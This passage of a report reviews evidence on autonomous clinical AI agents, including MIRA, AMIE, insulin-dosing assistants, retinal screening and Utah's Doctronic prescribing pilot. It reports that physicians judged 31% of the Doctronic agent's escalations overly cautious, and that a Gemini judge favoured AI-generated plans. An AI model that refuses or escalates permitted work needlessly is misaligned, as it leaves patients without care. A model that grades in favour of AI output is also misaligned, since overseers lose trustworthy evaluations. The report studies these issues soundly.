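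The choice of cases is harder to fix. Every patient in the main test had one of the eight conditions and was ill enough to be admitted to hospital. The test included no patients whose stomach pain turned out to be nothing serious, though they make up a large part of emergency work. The team also excluded 26 of the 600 cases that doctors examined because the files lacked vital evidence, such as a chest X-ray taken at another hospital. That is reasonable when scoring a test, but a working agent would meet such patients and have to notice what was missing.

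### AMIE over several visits

Emergency diagnosis is mostly a single decision, but much of the care that firms hope to automate involves adjusting treatment over months. Liévin, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, tested Google's system, AMIE, on this kind of work by comparing it with 21 primary-care doctors in 100 multi-visit scenarios from five medical specialties. Actors played the patients by text chat. AMIE and the doctors had access to the same British clinical guidelines.

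The slower of AMIE's two agents plans the treatment. It searches the guidelines while writing four draft plans, then uses the guideline text to merge the drafts into a final plan. The process takes about 80 seconds. Each item in the plan can cite a guideline, so a doctor who doubts an item can look up its source.

The Decoder reports that specialists judged 95% of AMIE's first-visit plans appropriate, compared with 72% of the doctors'. AMIE matched the doctors in overall reasoning about management, but its plans were more precise and followed guidelines more closely. Julie Jacko, a professor of health informatics at Edinburgh, interpreted this as a difference in precision and completeness more than in whether the care was correct. Alfonso Valencia of the Barcelona Supercomputing Centre told Science Media Centre Spain that following guidelines closely may or may not help in practice, where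 doctors often need to adapt them to the patient. An 85-year-old with five diseases could qualify for a dozen drugs under five guidelines, and a good doctor might stop half of them.

A separate test, RxQA, is closer to the prescribing that Utah has permitted. Its questions come from two national drug formularies, and pharmacists checked them. AMIE beat the doctors on the harder questions, but even on the easier ones the best score was below 75%. An agent that prescribed alone would need a much better record on the drugs in its own formulary. A short formulary helps because a firm can test the agent thoroughly on every drug in it.

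Xing also noted that in AMIE's earlier study with real patients, doctors wrote more practical and cost-effective plans than AMIE did. The *Nature* study again used actors as patients and did not address that result.

### Agreement with a clinician

The main published evidence on Doctronic's agent is *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (2025), a paper by the company's staff. It compared the agent with clinicians in 500 urgent-care telehealth encounters. The agent's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of them, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Experts who reviewed the cases where the diagnoses differed preferred the agent's in 36% and the clinician's in 9%, and judged the two equally good in the rest.

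These figures are high but have several weaknesses as evidence for unsupervised prescribing. Concordance has the limits that the American College of Physicians described, since both sides can miss the same thing. The plans also agreed much more often than the diagnoses, which is odd. Perhaps many patients had minor illnesses that need the same treatment whatever the diagnosis, or perhaps the standard for a match was loose. Urgent care also differs from renewing a heart drug for someone who feels fine.

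A language model also did part of the judging, which can affect the results. While designing AMIE, its developers asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to choose between plans generated by AMIE's planning agent and reference plans for the same cases. On average, it chose the generated plans 75% to 95% of the time, whichever version of the agent had produced them. Liévin and colleagues attribute this to language models' known tendency to favour longer answers and text like their own. They used the automatic scores only to compare designs and relied on specialist doctors in the main study. MIRA's markers seem to have been less biased, probably because they had narrower questions to answer, such as whether two diagnoses were the same. A firm that uses a model to judge whole treatment plans should check a good sample of its judgements against those of independent clinicians.

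### Rare errors and omissions

An average score counts every error equally. Two agents that each got 990 of 1,000 prescription renewals right would both score 99%. One might have made ten trivial mistakes, such as sending a 30-day supply where 90 days would have been better. The other might have made nine mistakes of that kind and renewed a blood thinner for a woman with a bleeding ulcer.

Serious errors are also hard to count because they are rare. In the main safety check on MIRA, a board-certified physician audited 468 drug orders for 56 patients. The physician looked for dangerous interactions, doses too high for failing kidneys, allergies, drugs that disturb the heart's rhythm, unsafe opioid use and duplicate prescriptions, and found only duplication, in three cases. In one, MIRA correctly ordered two blood thinners together but did not specify when to stop one of them. The physician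 also marked the dose as incorrect in 11 orders and the route (by mouth or into a vein, for instance) in 15, but none of these counted as a severe prescribing error.

This is encouraging, but 56 patients is a small sample. When an audit finds no serious harm in *n* patients, the true rate could still be as high as roughly 3/*n*, at the usual 95% level of confidence. For 56 patients that is about 5%. To show that an agent seriously endangers fewer than one patient in 1,000, an auditor would need to check about 3,000 patients and find no such error. Even at a rate of one in 1,000, an agent that treated a million people would seriously endanger 1,000 of them. After a complaint about the size of the audit, Ferber and colleagues examined other medication data for all 311 patients and again found no severe errors. This adds to the evidence, but not enough to justify letting the agent work unsupervised.

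An audit of prescriptions also misses drugs that should have been ordered but weren't. None of the six dangers in MIRA's audit was a failure to treat. The guideline results do include some omissions. Among 38 patients with a clot in the lung, MIRA failed to meet the recommendation for a blood thinner in one case and the board-certified doctors in five. An untreated clot can kill, yet this failure has the same weight as a missing painkiller in the overall figure of 81%. A test that looked only for harmful orders would not have shown MIRA's advantage here.

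Omissions may be the main way language models endanger patients. Wu and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called NOHARM from 100 real cases that primary-care doctors had referred to specialists for advice. Experts rated the harm or benefit of taking or omitting each of more than 4,000 possible actions. The worst of the 31 models tested gave advice that risked severe harm in about 22% of cases, and omissions made up about 77% of the harmful errors. The best models were safer than generalist physicians. A model's scores on ordinary tests of medical knowledge predicted its safety only moderately well, so a regulator could not rely on exam results in place of a safety test.

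One plan in AMIE's supplement is for an invented patient with headaches and high blood pressure who has a phaeochromocytoma, an adrenal tumour that releases adrenaline-like hormones. The plan includes the right hormone tests. But, as Liévin and colleagues themselves point out, it leaves out genetic testing and does not explicitly consider whether the patient is in a hypertensive crisis, when blood pressure is high enough to damage organs within hours. A patient reading the plan at home would probably not notice what was missing.

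Under-triage, which means judging a case less urgent than it is, is an omission of this kind, since the patient goes home without the care they need. MIRA was tested for this separately because all the patients in its main test had needed admission. The separate test used 80 cases of pneumonia and lung clots, written for the purpose. MIRA admitted all 38 patients who needed it and 9 of the 42 who could safely have gone home. Unnecessary admissions are a safer mistake than under-triage, but they take up beds that a full hospital needs.

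MIRA caught all 20 of the patients with lung clots who needed admission, but the lower limit for its true success rate is 83%, according to the supplement. The cases were also variations on only ten originals for each disease, so they give less information than 80 separate patients would. Other systems have done worse, including a health assistant that missed its targets for under-triage in a 2026 study in *JMIR Formative Research*. An agent that talks to people at home has a harder task than MIRA had, because it must usually decide without blood tests or a scan.

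### What a simulated patient leaves out

Ferber and colleagues checked 933 conversations and found none in which the program playing MIRA's patients gave away the diagnosis. They also reworded questions to the program, and a physician judged its answers consistent in 99.4% of 622 pairs. However, a reviewer had criticized the simulated patient for being a "perfect historian". Its answers came from notes that a doctor had already organized, after asking the questions that seemed important at the time.

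Real patients may forget the name of a drug, mention chest pain last, say they are fine because they want to go home, or ask a relative to answer for them. If the original doctor never asked about a recent flight, the simulated patient has no reliable information to give when MIRA asks. There was some sign of this in the checks, where 14% of the sampled answers given to residents and specialists concerned matters that the recorded history could not confirm, compared with less than 1% for MIRA. The doctors may have been asking unnecessary questions, or they may have been looking for something missing from the notes.

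Ferber and colleagues reran 80 cases with six changes that made the patient more difficult, including a very anxious patient, one who insisted on being healthy, and patients who spoke only German or only French. MIRA's accuracy was 94% on the unaltered cases and lower under every change, down to 84% in the worst. With the patient who claimed to be healthy it fell to 86%, as eight diagnoses went from right to wrong and two from wrong to right. Ferber and colleagues nonetheless told the reviewers that performance did not degrade, and The Decoder reported that it held steady. None of the drops is statistically reliable after correction for the number of comparisons, but with 80 cases even a fairly large effect could fail that test. Patients who insist they are well are common enough that the test should be repeated with several hundred cases.

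Simulation also leaves out deterioration and physical examination. MIRA's patients did not get worse while waiting for a result, and it never had to notice that somebody looked grey or was struggling to finish a sentence, because a doctor had already examined them and written down the findings. This may not matter much for an agent that works beside a nurse, who can supply the findings, but when an agent treats people at home, nobody has examined them first.

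The actors who played AMIE's patients were probably more lifelike than the program that played MIRA's, since they could respond as people do. But they followed scripts, typed their answers and had no reason to lie or to stop taking their tablets. Tests of this kind also end with the plan, so they cannot show whether a patient would understand, afford or follow it.

### Older models and newer ones

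MIRA uses OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, and AMIE uses Gemini 1.5 Flash. These models were already old when the papers appeared, and all of them have much stronger successors. A similar agent built in late 2026 would therefore probably be more accurate than the published scores indicate.

AMIE's developers combined two agents with guideline search and special training to improve on an ordinary language model. This gave a large gain with Gemini 1.5 Flash, but the same structure gave almost none with the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did nearly as well without it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and GPT-5 also scored about as well as AMIE on RxQA with no medical system around them.

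This helps developers but complicates approval. If most of an agent's skill comes from the underlying model, replacing that model could change the agent's behaviour more than any edit to the medical software. Even if the new version scored higher on average, it might make serious errors that the old one avoided. When the firm reran its tests, it would have to check the individual cases that the old version got right and the new one got wrong.

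Researchers have begun to study how certain agents appear, as well as how often they are right. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* describes an agent that runs entirely on local computers, so that patient data need not leave the hospital. Its developers analysed its accuracy and apparent certainty on a later version of MIRA's cases and two other benchmarks. Certainty matters because an agent must recognise doubtful cases to pass them to a doctor. An agent that is wrong in 10% of cases but doubtful about nearly all of those errors can act on fewer mistakes than one that is wrong in 3% and always confident.

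Outsiders can repeat some of these tests. MIRA's code is public, and researchers can apply for access to the hospital records. Google has not released AMIE, so, as Valencia complained, nobody else can check its results.

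## What trials with real patients show

Researchers have tested far fewer agents on real patients than on old records or actors playing patients. Ardic found in November 2026 that most evidence on clinical agents still came from technical validation, proof-of-concept systems and conceptual frameworks. The existing trials cover a few tasks, such as taking a history before a visit, coaching people to lose weight, adjusting doses of insulin or heart drugs, and reading photographs of the retina.

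The trials also measure different things. A health outcome is an event or condition that matters directly to the patient, such as a stroke, a hospital stay or lost sight. A surrogate, such as weight or blood sugar, is a measurement that usually changes along with the outcome. A process measure records whether care happened as intended, such as whether someone had an eye examination or whether a doctor found an agent's summary useful. An agent can do well on process measures without improving patients' health.

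### Taking a history before the visit

AMIE, Google's conversational agent, was first tested with real patients at a primary-care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 adults who had booked an urgent appointment and chatted with AMIE by text up to five days beforehand. AMIE asked about the complaint and summarised the answers so that the patient could correct them. It then listed possible diagnoses and, on request, next steps to raise with the doctor. The doctor received a transcript and a summary before the visit. AMIE did not order tests or prescribe anything.

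A physician watched every chat live through a shared screen and had to stop it if someone seemed at risk of harming themselves or others, if AMIE was causing serious distress, if the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. None of the 100 chats met these criteria.

Brodeur and colleagues report that supervisors still spoke to patients about the content of three chats. One supervisor asked further questions to rule out an emergency, another explained when to seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE, which had described a past operation as upcoming. Reports of the version that *The Lancet* published in October 2026 give a higher count. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) says that physicians corrected or added to as many as six chats. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose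 patients before GPs* mentions one hallucination and five chats with added clinical information. It also reports that a doctor later rated one chat "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed a possible cancer and the patient became anxious.

None of the 100 chats was stopped, but the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%, by the rule used earlier for MIRA's drug orders. The choice of patients limits the result more than the sample size does. Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, so AMIE sent nobody to emergency care and the study could not test whether it would do so when necessary. Yet two of the supervisors' three remarks concerned emergencies. The study also excluded pregnant patients, people with mental-health complaints and anyone without a laptop or desktop computer. Two patients still turned out during the chat to have a pregnancy-related or mental-health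 concern that differed from the reason on their booking, and the team removed them. Such patients would regularly use an agent open to the public.

To judge AMIE's diagnoses, three doctors reviewed the records of the 98 patients who kept their appointments, eight weeks after each visit, and settled on a final diagnosis for each. AMIE's first suggestion was right in 56% of cases, its top three included the right answer in 75%, and its full list of up to seven included it in 90%. No test had confirmed the diagnosis for 52 patients, so their final diagnosis depended largely on the judgement of a clinician who might have read AMIE's list. AMIE scored slightly higher on these cases, possibly because its list influenced some of the clinicians, or because minor illnesses that need no test are easier to guess.

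Other doctors compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with the clinicians', without knowing which was which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the appropriateness and safety of the plans. The clinicians' plans did better on practicality and cost, perhaps because the clinicians could examine the patient and read the medical record as well as AMIE's transcript. Nobody acted on AMIE's plans, which the researchers stored only for rating, so the finding on safety rests only on doctors' opinions of the written plans.

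Brodeur and colleagues also extracted the probability AMIE gave each diagnosis in its working notes. AMIE became more confident as a chat went on, but its confidence did not predict whether it was right. An agent that escalated only the cases it was unsure about would therefore fail to escalate many of its mistakes.

Clinicians read the transcript and completed a survey for 44 visits. They found the transcript helpful for preparing in 33 of those visits, and in 57% they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. Another 16 surveys came from clinicians who had not had a chance to read it. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether visits went better than they would have without AMIE. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026), in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, acknowledge that it supports no quantitative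 claim of efficacy. According to Hits Radio, the *Lancet* paper concludes that the evidence does not yet support autonomous diagnosis, triage or management.

Google's next study has the comparison group that this one lacked. Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced it in February with Included Health, a US healthcare provider, in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*. They plan to recruit consenting patients across the country and compare care that uses Google's AI with standard practice in virtual visits. The study was then awaiting ethics approval. When the AMIE paper appeared in *Nature*, Google said it had launched the study, but it has not yet published results. The announcement did not include the sample size, the main endpoint or how closely clinicians would supervise the AI. If a physician again watches every conversation, the trial could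 show that the AI is useful but would provide little evidence of how it performs alone.

A large sample alone does not solve this problem. Google Research's *SymptomAI* describes a randomised study in which 13,917 people talked to one of five experimental agents about their symptoms. The study was designed to compare ways of conducting the interview, so it is better evidence about how ordinary people describe their symptoms than about whether an agent improves their health.

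### Coaching people at risk of diabetes

In the largest randomised trial here in which software replaced people, the software's task was to help adults with prediabetes, which carried little immediate danger. People with prediabetes have blood sugar above normal but below the level for type 2 diabetes. US doctors can refer them to a year-long programme in which a coach helps a group to eat better, exercise and lose weight. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025) describes the trial, published in *JAMA*, in which 368 adults were randomly referred either to one of four such programmes, delivered remotely, or to an app with no coach. The app chose personal notifications about food, weight and activity using reinforcement learning, a method by which software adjusts its actions according to the results.

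After 12 months, 31.7% of the app group and 31.9% of the coached group had met the official benchmark for reducing the risk of diabetes. People could meet it in any of three ways:

- losing at least 5% of their weight
- losing at least 4% and exercising for 150 minutes a week
- lowering their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over about three months, by at least 0.2 percentage points

This was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a treatment is worse than its comparator by more than a margin set in advance, in this case 15 percentage points. Given the size of the groups, the app's true success rate could plausibly have been as much as about 8 points below the coaches', so the trial met its target easily. But the margin was generous, because an app with only slightly more than half the coaches' success rate would still have fallen within it.

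A larger share of people started the app than the coached programmes (93.4% against 82.7%), and a larger share completed it (63.9% against 50.3%). The two groups had almost the same success rate, so the app may have done less for each person who finished, or it may have kept people who would have dropped out of a coached programme and were less likely to succeed in either. Either way, the app could still be worthwhile because it can take on far more people than a limited number of coaches can.

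The trial measured surrogates for diabetes rather than new cases of the disease. The argument for a health benefit therefore relies on older research, in which people in coached programmes were 58% less likely to develop diabetes. This inference is reasonable because weight loss probably helps whether a person or an AI prompted it. However, the trial had no untreated group, so it is unknown how many participants would have met the benchmark without either programme. Ordinary variation between tests could produce a 0.2-point fall in HbA1c in some people.

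The app's task also carried fairly little risk. Participants kept their own doctors and could not take drugs that affect blood sugar or weight during the trial. A badly chosen notification might waste someone's time, but it is much less dangerous than a badly chosen insulin dose, which could put them in hospital.

### Adjusting insulin and heart drugs

Insulin dosing is well suited to automation because patients can measure its effect at home. Someone who starts long-acting insulin checks their blood sugar each morning and raises the dose in small steps until their blood sugar reaches the target. Doctors often write down the rule for raising the dose, but patients may be afraid to follow it and then wait weeks for an appointment.

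In 2023 Ashwin Nayak, Sharif Vakili and colleagues at Stanford published a small trial of a voice assistant for adjusting insulin doses in *JAMA Network Open*. They randomised 32 adults with type 2 diabetes to the assistant or to usual care for eight weeks. The assistant ran on a smart speaker and asked each day about blood sugar and insulin use, then told the patient what dose to take under a protocol the doctor had chosen. No clinician approved the individual changes.

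Patients using the assistant took a median of 15 days to reach a stable, suitable dose. More than half of the usual-care group had not reached one when the trial ended. Thirteen of the 16 people with the assistant achieved good blood-sugar control, compared with four of the 16 without it. Insulin adherence was about 83% with the assistant and 50% without it.

These differences are large, but the assistant contacted people every day and usual care did not, so some patients might have done as well with a daily phone call from a nurse reading out the same rule. A larger trial of a different device, d-Nav, partly addressed this problem by giving both groups the same number of visits and calls from clinicians over six months (Bergenstal et al., 2019, *The Lancet*). One group also used the device, which recommended each insulin dose. Among the 181 participants, average HbA1c fell by 1.0 percentage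 point with the device and 0.3 without it, and dangerously low blood sugar was no more common with the device.

The insulin studies therefore provide some of the best evidence that software can adjust a drug and improve a patient's condition without a clinician approving each step. Neither system used a large language model to work out the dose. Vakili later co-founded UpDoc, which develops AI assistants for managing medicines between visits. A newer assistant that allows freer conversation may be easier to use, but it can also misinterpret what patients say in new ways, so the Stanford result may not apply to it.

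Heart failure is harder because several drugs interact with one another and with the patient's kidneys. In HFrEF, a common form, the heart pumps out too little blood with each beat. Guidelines recommend four types of drug, and a doctor has to raise the doses of most of them in steps while checking blood pressure, kidney function and potassium. Only 46% of patients admitted with heart failure in England in 2024 promptly received all four types, according to Navarese, Leader and colleagues (2026) in *Design and Architecture of a Generative-AI-Supported, Nonphysician-Delivered Model for GDMT Optimization*.

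The pilot trial ASSIST-HF SIRIO randomised 60 patients newly diagnosed with heart failure at one English hospital. In the AI group, staff with no medical or nursing training saw or telephoned each patient every two weeks. They read questions from a script and entered the answers and the latest blood results into a system built on GPT-4. The system searched heart-failure guidelines and recommended whether to start, increase or delay each drug. Fixed limits were meant to stop it recommending an increase if, for example, potassium was too high. A cardiologist who never met the patient reviewed every recommendation during the visit, could change it, and issued the prescription. The other group had ordinary appointments with doctors or specialist nurses.

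After 12 weeks, the AI group was taking doses closer to those recommended for every type of drug. It also had lower levels of NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, and fewer hospital admissions. The cardiologists recorded no disagreement with the AI on safety. Navarese and colleagues treat all their findings as hypothesis-generating because the trial had only 30 patients in each group, a sample size chosen for feasibility.

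The visits may explain much of the improvement. Patients in the AI group had one every two weeks, while the others came when they needed to and the clinic had room. In STRONG-HF, an earlier trial without AI, clinicians saw one group frequently after a hospital stay and raised their drug doses quickly. Within six months, 15% of that group had died or returned to hospital with heart failure, compared with 23% under usual care. A fairer test of the English system would give both groups fortnightly visits and have specialist nurses choose the treatment in one group.

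The system might be valuable even if the whole benefit came from the schedule, because it let untrained staff run visits that the hospital had too few specialists to provide. It saved cardiologists the time spent talking to patients, but they still had to approve every drug change. Navarese and colleagues call this supervision "minimal". ADVOCATE, a programme of the US health research agency ARPA-H, aims to give AI considerably more autonomy in heart care.

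### Screening eyes and checking blood pressure

Autonomous retinal screening has the longest record in routine use. The FDA authorised one such program, IDx-DR, in 2018. In its main trial, held in ten primary-care clinics, Abràmoff and colleagues (2018, *npj Digital Medicine*) compared its results with those of specialist image readers in 819 people with diabetes. IDx-DR detected 87% of the patients who had more than mild eye disease and correctly cleared 91% of those who did not.

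An accurate test helps only the patients who take it, and many people with diabetes never get to the eye clinic. Wolf and colleagues (2024), in *Nature Communications*, randomised 164 people aged 8 to 21 to an AI eye examination during their diabetes appointment or a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group had an eye examination within six months, compared with 22% of the referral group. Of those with an abnormal AI result, 64% then saw an eye specialist.

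Neither trial measured sight. The case for benefit is still fairly strong, because treatment can prevent much of the blindness caused by diabetes, but only if the disease is found. The program works alone mainly on negative results, which nobody checks, while anyone with a positive result sees a specialist. If it misses early disease, the next yearly screening will often catch it, since the condition usually worsens slowly. Yearly screening would not protect someone whom an agent wrongly reassured about a clot in the lung, because that person cannot wait a year for treatment.

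The evidence for telephone agents is weaker. Emory Healthcare, a health system in Atlanta, reported at an American Heart Association meeting in September 2025 that AI voice agents had called about 2,000 patients, mostly aged 65 or over, whose blood-pressure records had gaps. The agents asked for a recent reading or talked the patient through taking one, and referred worrying readings or symptoms to nurses or medical assistants. The calls reached 85% of patients, and Emory said each reading cost 89% less than with a nurse's call.

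These results show that many older people will talk to such an agent, and that it can collect blood pressure readings cheaply. More patients met the official target for controlled blood pressure after the calls, but this does not show that anyone's blood pressure fell. There was no comparison group, and patients whose pressure had been fine all along but whose records were out of date also counted as newly meeting the target.

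Hospital visits would be a better endpoint. *AI Startup Tom Health Cuts ER Trips by 28%* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports a 28% fall in emergency visits with an AI service that checks in with chronically ill patients between appointments. Such a fall is difficult to interpret without a randomised comparison, because people often join these services after a bad few months and many would have improved anyway. Those who answer regular check-ins may also look after themselves better than those who ignore them.

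### Better decisions without measurably better health

The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes a trial of a tool that advised clinicians but did not act for them. The tool improved their decisions, but the researchers found no statistically significant difference in the number of patients whose treatment had failed within 14 days. Pkhakadze (2026), in *Key Finding*, reports what appears to be the same trial and says it took place in Kenya and used ChatGPT-4o.

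Alastair Denniston, one of its authors, points out that many common illnesses clear up with little or no treatment. Better reasoning may therefore change outcomes too little for a trial to detect. The decisions that improved may also not have been the ones that mattered most to patients.

This also makes it harder to show that an unsupervised agent is safe. If most patients with sore throats recover without treatment, an agent could be noticeably worse than a doctor and still have the same failure rate after two weeks. The difference would appear in the few patients whose sore throat was caused by an abscess. Trials in routine primary care therefore need to measure rare serious events separately, or recruit more patients with conditions where a mistake has consequences.

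In a trial published in *NEJM AI*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults to a waiting list or to therapy from Therabot, a language-model chatbot developed at Dartmouth. Self-reported symptoms of depression and anxiety fell more in the Therabot group over four weeks. A waiting list is a weak comparator, since almost any regular attention might help, and the participants knew which group they were in. Staff also monitored Therabot's responses throughout and contacted participants when something seemed wrong.

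The evidence of benefit is strongest for insulin, where software improved blood sugar in two randomised trials. The evidence for prediabetes coaching is next strongest, with surrogate results about as good as those of human coaches. The heart-failure pilot recorded fewer hospital admissions, but it was too small, and its visit schedules too different, to attribute the reduction to the AI. For history-taking, retinal screening and blood-pressure calls, there are only process measures or accuracy figures, though the link between retinal screening and health is well established.

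### How far the trials removed the clinician

The table below starts with the tasks that clinicians supervised most closely.

| Task and patients | What the software did | Who watched | Comparator | Main measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to clinicians in primary care | Advised; clinicians decided | The treating clinician | Care without the tool | Treatment failure within 14 days | No significant difference |
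| Heart-failure drugs (60) | Recommended drug changes | A cardiologist approved each one | Usual clinic care | Feasibility, drug doses | Closer to recommended doses; fewer admissions |
| AMIE before urgent visits (100) | Took a history, listed diagnoses | A physician, live | None for the chats; clinicians for diagnoses and plans | Safety stops, ratings | No stops; similar ratings overall |
| Therabot (210) | Held therapy conversations | Staff monitored responses | Waiting list | Symptoms at four weeks | Larger improvement |
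| Emory blood-pressure calls (about 2,000) | Collected readings | Nurses and assistants took referred cases | None | Calls and readings completed | Reached 85% of patients |
| d-Nav for insulin (181) | Recommended each dose | Clinicians at scheduled visits and calls | The same contacts, no device | HbA1c at six months | Down 1.0 point, against 0.3 |
| Stanford voice assistant for insulin (32) | Changed doses under a doctor's protocol | No approval of each change | Usual care | Time to a suitable dose, adherence | 15 days, against more than 56 |
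| IDx-DR accuracy (819) | Read retinal images | No specialist at the clinic | Specialist image readers | Detection of disease | Found 87%; correctly cleared 91% |
| Retinal screening for the young (164) | Gave a result on the spot | Specialist after an abnormal result | Referral to an eye specialist | Examination completed | 100%, against 22% |
| Diabetes prevention (368) | Coached by notifications | No coach; own doctor for other care | Human coaches | Risk-reduction benchmark at 12 months | 31.7%, against 31.9% |

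The language models that discussed symptoms or recommended drugs worked under close supervision. The systems with the most freedom had much narrower jobs, like raising a dose by a fixed step, classifying an image or sending a reminder to go for a walk. No trial in the table shows one agent with both the abilities of the language models and the safety record of the narrow systems, although supporters of unsupervised care sometimes cite the two together.

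Other patient-facing chatbots have mostly followed the same pattern. Brodeur and colleagues mention Mo, a chatbot from the French health insurer Alan, where a physician must rate each reply within 15 minutes. They also cite Hippocratic AI, a US company whose agents handle only low-risk, non-diagnostic tasks and can hand the patient to a nurse.

Even in the least supervised trials, clinicians kept a good deal of responsibility. Doctors decided that the Stanford patients needed insulin and chose the rule for adjusting it. In the diabetes programme, the app replaced a lifestyle coach, and the participants' doctors kept treating their other conditions. Neither trial required software to recognise that a patient had a different disease from the one on the referral. A doctor may spot this in passing during a routine visit, and missing it is one of the main risks of having an agent take over the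 visit.

None of these trials compared an agent working alone with the same agent under a clinician's supervision, as the trial suggested earlier for prescription renewals would. Such a trial would have to be large to detect a difference in serious harm. If one patient in 1,000 came to serious harm with a clinician checking the agent and two in 1,000 did without one, the trial would need roughly 23,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is far more than the trials in the table enrolled, though a statewide prescribing service might treat that many people within a few years.

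## What the Utah prescribing pilots have found

Utah's prescribing pilots have started small, though they might eventually treat that many people. The only results the state appears to have published by late 2026 come from the first five months of Doctronic's pilot, when a physician still approved every renewal. Those results mainly cover how often the physicians agreed with the agent and include little about patients' health.

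### How the Doctronic pilot began

Doctronic approached Utah partly because the state had what Adam Oskowitz called the "most mature AI sandbox", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Doctronic, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the state's licensing division signed a 12-month agreement on 23 and 24 October 2025. The division promised not to treat the AI agent's prescription renewals as unlicensed practice as long as Doctronic followed its protocol. Either the Office or Doctronic could end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

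The service went live in December 2025, according to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*. Some reports give January 2026, when the state announced it. The medical licensing board learned of the agreement only after the launch. On 20 April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking for a suspension (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) declined the next day. By July the FDA had signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

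The state has since given its critics a larger role. Zach Boyd, the Office's director, told Fierce Healthcare that the Office had formed a joint working group with the board. Clinicians now review proposed pilots and help set evidence standards through a body described in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Clinical AI Advisory Network*. Michelle Mello, who had criticised the pilot's lack of independent evaluation, is listed as an adviser in *Healthcare AI*, a set of State of Utah slides for the licensing board.

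### The protocol and its three phases

A renewal follows the steps described earlier for lisinopril. The patient pays $4, according to Mondaq's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, while a video visit with a Doctronic doctor costs $39. Doctronic reports the renewal to Surescripts, where the patient's own doctor can find it, according to Managed Healthcare Executive.

The protocol does not specify how many renewals a patient can have before seeing a clinician, and leaves the limit for each drug to "the accepted standard of care".

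Doctronic also uses a language model to review every conversation the agent has for invented facts and departures from guidelines, and the system logs each decision so that a physician can trace it. In the third phase, this automated review and the pharmacist will be the only checks on at least 90% of the renewals the agent approves.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review | Measures added |
|---|---|---|---|
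| 1 | First 250 | Approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy | Share of requests the agent approves; agreement with physicians; whether the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Checks every decision afterwards | How often patients or pharmacists ask for a physician |
| 3 | Everyone after that | Checks 5–10% of renewals each month | Patient satisfaction; time from request to pharmacy |

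The third phase also includes a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and a yearly review of performance and clinical outcomes. No earlier phase has a benchmark for health, such as whether patients' blood pressure stays under control. Doctronic could not easily collect blood pressure readings. A comment in Drug Topics (2026) pointed out that the agent, unlike a pharmacist, cannot measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril.

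The agreement does not set a pass mark for any of these measures. In its April reply to the board, the state said that Doctronic must show consistent safety in the first phase before starting the second, but did not set a numerical threshold. The Office could therefore hold Doctronic in the first phase well beyond 250 patients, or let it move on with a level of agreement that the board would find alarming.

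Press accounts describe the phases differently. Fierce Healthcare reports that physicians will check 10% of cases in the second phase, which would mean about 100 patients' files instead of all 1,000. Mondaq reports that physicians approve the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. Neither version matches the agreement, although the Office's director can amend the protocol in writing.

### Which drugs the agent may renew

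The formulary attached to the agreement has 192 entries, including antidepressants, contraceptives, inhalers, statins, diabetes tablets, glaucoma drops and drugs that prevent blood clots. Some entries, such as melatonin, ibuprofen and vitamin E, are sold in the United States without a prescription. The agent may not renew controlled substances, injectable drugs, short courses of antibiotics or drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, so warfarin and lithium are not on the list. Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that Doctronic hopes to add some injectables, such as GLP-1 drugs for diabetes, once the system has proved safe.

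The exclusion of drugs that need monitoring is not strict, because the list of permitted drugs includes levothyroxine and metformin. Doctors usually check thyroid hormone levels about once a year in people taking levothyroxine, and the Office itself gives kidney tests for metformin as an example of what a full health record would add. The agent asks patients whether they have had the right tests, but it cannot reliably check the results.

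The entries also name drugs without giving doses or forms. Hydrocortisone could mean a mild cream for a rash or the tablets that keep someone with adrenal failure alive. US labelling limits tablets of the painkiller ketorolac to five days' use, so a 30-day renewal would make no sense unless the entry refers to the eye drops. Doctronic's software presumably has more detailed rules than the public list.

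The list is also long enough that the first phase could miss some drugs. With 192 entries and 250 patients, the phase averages little more than one patient per drug, and common drugs will account for most requests. If a drug makes up one request in 1,000, there is a 78% chance that nobody asks for it in the first 250. The agent could then renew it alone in the second phase without a physician ever having approved its work on that drug. Mondaq's version would be safer in this respect, because 250 renewals in each of the formulary's nine drug classes would mean 2,250 approved in advance.

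### Results from the first five months

In May 2026, Utah released a data sheet on the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for reasons such as complications or a need for new lab work. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the other 9%. Physicians thought 69% of the escalations were appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

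A second physician then looked at the recommended renewals that the first had questioned, and in most cases thought the extra information unnecessary. Fierce Healthcare reports that one or other physician found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. For 1,000 requests, the percentages work out roughly as follows:

| What happened | Requests |
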